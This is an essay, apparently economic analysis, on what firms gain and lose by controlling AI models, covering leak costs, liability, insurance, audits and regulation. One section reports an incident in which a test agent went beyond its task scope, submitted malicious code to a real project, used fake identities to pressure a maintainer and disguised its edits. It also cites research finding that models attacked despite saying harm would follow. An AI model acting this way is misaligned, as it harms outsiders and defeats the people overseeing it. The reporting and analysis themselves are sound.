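In the earlier invented example, where a leak would cost $30 million, the hosted model was worth $0.60 million a year more than the contained one. Suppose the head of security makes the choice, and counts leaks, interruptions and running costs in full but only a tenth of the lost quality, because other departments bear the rest. He picks the contained model because, by his reckoning, it saves $0.40 million a year and loses only $0.10 million in quality. If a leak would cost $100 million, the contained model is better for the organisation as a whole, by $0.45 million a year. But a sales director who counts only a tenth of the leak risk would pick the hosted model,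 because the contained one would appear to save $0.10 million a year and lose $1 million in quality.

A company can correct for this by charging each department for the risk that its data will leak. If a leak would cost $100 million, the sales department would pay $2 million a year for using the hosted model and $0.5 million for using the contained one, which would give its director a reason to care about the difference.

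Fear of blame can also lead buyers away from containment. Computer buyers used to say that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM. Suppose a manager's colleagues would blame him for every leak from a server he chose to run, but for only one in five leaks at a famous supplier that everyone else uses. If the yearly chance of a leak is 0.5% with the server and 2% with the supplier, his chance of being blamed is 0.5% with the server and 0.4% with the supplier. The supplier is slightly safer for him, although it is four times as likely to leak. In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein described this kind of herding, in which managers who worry about their reputations copy one another partly because they share the blame if everyone is wrong. Herding may explain some of the premium that customers paid for closed models in 2025.

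### Who pays when a model does harm

A company that puts a chatbot in front of its customers is generally responsible for what the chatbot tells them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers.

The company can try to recover its loss from the model's supplier, but suppliers' contracts commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. For a customer paying $750,000 a year, that cap would cover 2.5% of a $30 million loss. Some makers also promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output. Open-weight licences typically disclaim all liability, so an organisation that hosts its own model usually has nobody to claim against, though the protection it gives up is fairly small.

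European law may raise the cost of control. A new EU product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence, and a company that substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model and sells the result could therefore take on liability that would otherwise stay with the developer.

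### What insurers now exclude

For years most liability policies did not mention AI, so they covered it by default. The law firm Fenwick compares this with "silent cyber" cover, which insurers ended by excluding cyber risks from ordinary policies and selling separate cyber policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording, introduced exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury. A narrower one, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes libel.

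Insurers can choose whether to use these exclusion forms. The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A hospital's air-gapped model fits that definition just as a hosted one does, so isolating a model does not restore an organisation's cover.

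AI exclusions may also apply to more claims than buyers expect. If an employee uses a chatbot to polish one paragraph of an advertisement that libels a competitor, the insurer could argue that the whole claim arises out of generative AI and is therefore excluded. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over whether such claims are covered. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

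It is unclear how many organisations have lost cover. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. According to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies by November, and most clients had not checked theirs. A company that doesn't know about an exclusion can't take it into account when choosing a model.

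For a company that has read its policy, the effect depends on which cover it has lost. Leaks usually fall under a separate cyber policy. Suppose the cyber insurer would have paid half the cost of a $100 million leak but stops covering AI. The company's own loss then rises from $50 million to $100 million. In the earlier example, the two models broke even at a loss of $70 million, so the company should now switch from the hosted model to the contained one.

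Losing general liability cover has the opposite effect, because it makes wrong answers more expensive. Suppose each failure leads to an average of $5 in claims that the insurer used to pay. The contained model fails 100,000 more times a year than the hosted one, which adds $0.5 million to its cost and raises the break-even leak cost from $70 million to about $103 million. The January exclusions concern general liability, so they may increase demand for accurate models more than demand for contained ones.

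Insurers could encourage control directly by covering AI only on certain conditions. After a wave of ransomware attacks, many cyber insurers began refusing to cover companies that let staff log in with just a password. But the same conditions may not work for AI. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Her company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she benefits if they believe they need it.

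A few insurers cover AI errors. In April 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for companies whose customers sue them over a faulty AI tool. It pays if the tool has become clearly worse than it was in an initial test. A buyer who keeps one version of a model can repeat that test on the same weights. If a supplier hosts the model, it may have replaced that version by the time of the claim. If such policies become common, they could give buyers a financial reason to want control over which version they use.

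### Promises that buyers can't check

A buyer willing to pay for control may not be able to tell whether a supplier provides it. The economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how this kind of uncertainty can destroy a market. Sellers of used cars know which cars are bad, but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers offer even less.

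The same could happen to promises of privacy. Suppose buyers would pay an extra $100,000 a year for a host that keeps no data, and keeping that promise costs the host $70,000. If buyers believe that only half the hosts keep the promise, and can't tell which ones, they will pay only $50,000 for it. An honest host would then lose $20,000 a year on each customer and stop offering the service, even though buyers and honest hosts could both have gained from it. Only dishonest hosts would remain. Honest hosts can make a profit only if buyers believe that more than 70% of hosts keep their word.

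Customers of small hosts had reason to doubt promises of privacy after the problems that came to light on OpenRouter in November 2026. An honest but unfamiliar host will find it hard to charge more for privacy until it can prove that it keeps customers' data private. A famous supplier has an advantage because it has more business to lose if someone catches it lying.

### Whether certificates help

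ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is the best-known certification for AI management. It requires a company to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and audit itself. An outside certifier checks that the company meets these requirements.

The certificate is evidence of orderly management, but a hospital can't use it to check whether a host deletes the hospital's letters. Anthropic obtained it in January 2025 and imposed its 30-day retention rule 17 months later, and the rule didn't conflict with the certificate. A buyer who cares about retention would learn more from a SOC 2 Type 2 report, provided it covers deletion and the product the buyer wants. For that report, an auditor tests whether particular controls worked over several months.

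A certificate with weak standards can even attract the companies it should exclude. The economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites with and without the TRUSTe privacy seal and found that those with it were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's standards were too loose to keep them out.

Who pays the auditor also matters. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues stopped some factories from choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Instead, a central fund paid randomly assigned auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit.

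This experience is relevant to the safety standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google discussed in September (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*). A common standard would make suppliers easier to compare, but buyers should ask who would choose and pay the people checking that suppliers meet it.

### The July 2026 attack on a real software project

Certificates and privacy terms mostly concern data. Buyers of AI agents may also want to control what a model does, and a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why. AISI had been asking seven models to break into simulated networks. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The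 agent created several fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

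AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the models' cyber safeguards. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within its scope. These conditions made the attack more likely but don't fully explain it, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still went beyond its scope.

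Switching suppliers might not solve the problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found similar results with other suppliers' models, though Mythos 5 behaved worst. It often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. So a buyer can't establish how an agent will behave just by questioning it.

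Running the model on the buyer's own server would not have prevented the attack either. The agents used the internet connection that AISI had left open, without breaking out of its sandbox. A firewall like the Bonn hospital's would have stopped them. AISI is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent while it runs. Both work with hosted models, as long as the agent's tools run on machines the buyer controls.

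Such behaviour seems to be rare, at least in the records Anthropic has searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests. In each case, the model had been wrongly connected to the internet, and its instructions described the exercise as a simulation. A search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, though an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four.

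### Whether such incidents change what companies buy

Nobody has published purchasing data that isolates the effect of the AISI incident. Frontier models' share of use on Ramp's platform fell in the weeks after AISI published its account on 4 August, but businesses had been moving to cheaper models for months, so price is a more likely cause. Mythos 5 was also available only to selected organisations, so there was little general business to lose.

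Anthropic's product announcements suggest that customers were pressing the company harder about data than about how agents behave. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the company's response to security incidents and its new customer-held storage, which answered complaints about data retention rather than agent behaviour.

Only some companies change their AI policy after an incident. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, describes a survey of 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe and the Gulf. Four in five said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year, and 40% of those organisations changed their AI policy as a result. Incidents included anything from data exposure to bad decisions by agents, and the survey did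 not cover purchases. Three-quarters of the executives expected agents to have some power to make decisions by 2027, but only 37% said their oversight was designed to grow with the use of agents.

Researchers could test whether incidents create demand for control by comparing what companies spend on network limits and monitoring for agents before and after a well-publicised incident. Companies whose agents have no internet access would be a useful comparison group, since they would have less reason to respond.

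Some buyers do want control over a model's behaviour, but often so that it will do more. Hugging Face wanted a model that would analyse an attack without refusing. Digital Journal's *US court refuses to overturn Pentagon ban on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Neither organisation wanted a model that would refuse more often to protect outsiders.

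### Harm to people who are not customers

The maintainer whom the AISI agent tried to deceive had no contract with AISI or Anthropic. Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction an externality. Buyers have little reason to pay to prevent such costs, so they may buy less control than would be worthwhile for society.

Suppose network limits and monitoring for a company's agents cost $0.3 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a serious attack on outsiders from 2% to 0.5%. An attack would cost the company $10 million in lawsuits and lost business, and other people $40 million that they could not recover. The controls would save the company only $0.15 million a year on average, so the company doesn't buy them. Counting everyone's losses, they would save $0.75 million a year, which is $0.45 million more than they cost.

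If the company had to pay for all the harm its agent did, it would buy the controls. But victims can only make it pay if they find out whose agent attacked them, which is difficult if the agent used Tor and false names. The law firm Lowenstein expects attribution and evidence to be among the main legal questions that such incidents raise. The company must also be able to pay, and a start-up with $5 million in assets can't lose more than that, however much damage its agent does.

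Governments that want control over AI also tend to act in their own interests. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a June 2026 workshop, reports that these governments worry mainly about dependence on foreign suppliers and rarely about large-scale dangers that countries share. When the US government cut off Fable 5, the main reaction abroad was concern about an American "kill switch" rather than the model's capabilities.

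Some kinds of control can even make outsiders less safe, because self-hosting removes the supplier's check for misuse.

### How weak rules for deployers can reduce safety

Regulation is the usual answer to an externality, and a government might start by regulating the organisations that deploy AI, since they know how they use it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could reduce safety.

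Their model has a maker, which builds a general AI system, and a deployer, which adapts it for a particular use. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both. The two companies agree how to split the revenue. The maker then chooses how safe to make the system, and the deployer can raise its safety further. Either can walk away if it would lose money.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue equals the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last. If they split revenue evenly, their profits are

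Maker's profit = ½ × final safety − (maker's safety)²

Deployer's profit = ½ × final safety − (final safety − maker's safety)²

Under the formulas for an even revenue split, each company adds 0.25 of safety without regulation, for a total of 0.50. Beyond that point, another unit of safety costs a company more than the half-unit of revenue it brings. If deployers must reach 0.49, the maker can add nothing, and the deployer will still add the full 0.49 because complying earns it a tiny profit. The maker saves its whole cost and loses very little revenue, while final safety falls to 0.49.

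| Minimum level required | Maker's safety | Final safety | Maker's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Deployer 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Deployer 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Maker 0.50, deployer 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum safety requirement for the deployer between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety here. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the maker would lose too much revenue by adding nothing to safety. A strict rule for deployers raises safety, but the maker takes all the profit.

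When the regulator sets suitable minimum levels for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without regulation. They could not achieve this by agreement, because once the maker had done its share, the deployer would earn more by doing less than it had promised. Under the rule, each company can rely on the other to do its share, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

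Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, at least one weak rule for deployers backfires whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. They find the same effect in simulations where the companies also invest in performance.

The result depends on several assumptions that may not hold. Revenue has to rise with safety, so customers must be able to recognise a safer product. If they can't, as in Akerlof's market, neither company would invest in safety without a rule, and a weak rule could only help. The maker must also expect the deployer to be able to replace any safety work the maker leaves out. A hospital can add a firewall and restrict an agent's permissions, but it can't retrain a hosted model to stop deceiving people. A maker with customers worldwide also probably wouldn't cut its safety work because one country had set a weak rule for hospitals. The theoretical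 model is a good reason to regulate makers as well as deployers, but it isn't evidence that any existing rule has backfired.

### Whether customers can create a market for control

Large customers can sometimes get control without regulation, as they did when Anthropic agreed to let them store their own records. Smaller customers that Anthropic considers eligible can now do the same.

Public purchasing can have a similar effect on private buyers. The economists Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel (2014) studied Californian cities that required new public buildings to meet a green building standard. Private developers in those cities adopted the standard more than developers in similar cities did, although the rule did not apply to them, and more local professionals trained in it. The EU's proposed assurance levels for cloud services could work the same way if hosts invest in meeting them for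 ministries and then sell the same service to banks. But a host's data practices are harder to inspect than a building, so the levels will need reliable auditors.

Smaller countries would have to buy together to have much influence. According to the Stanford memo, a "third stack" of open-weight models and varied hardware would be a viable alternative to American and Chinese suppliers only if a group of countries agreed on common purchasing standards. Each country would be tempted to make its own deal instead, and Washington might encourage this. A country may also get only one chance to threaten to withhold its business, because suppliers will then look for other customers.

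Demand for control also has to make it worthwhile for a developer to release a strong model. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a developer with a better model generally prefers to keep it closed because it can earn more from subscriptions. Developers of weaker models gain more from opening them because other companies then improve them. The paper's economic model has only one developer, so it omits the competition that may have led Moonshot to publish its strongest weights. But it suggests that a public buyer who wants strong open-weight models may have to compensate developers for the subscription revenue they give up.

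Public buyers could also pay for protection that private buyers have little reason to want, because a government answers to the people an AI agent might harm. The main conditions in the EU's proposed levels concern foreign access and interruptions. A ministry buying AI agents could add its own requirements, such as blocking all outgoing connections by default and having someone other than the supplier test the block.
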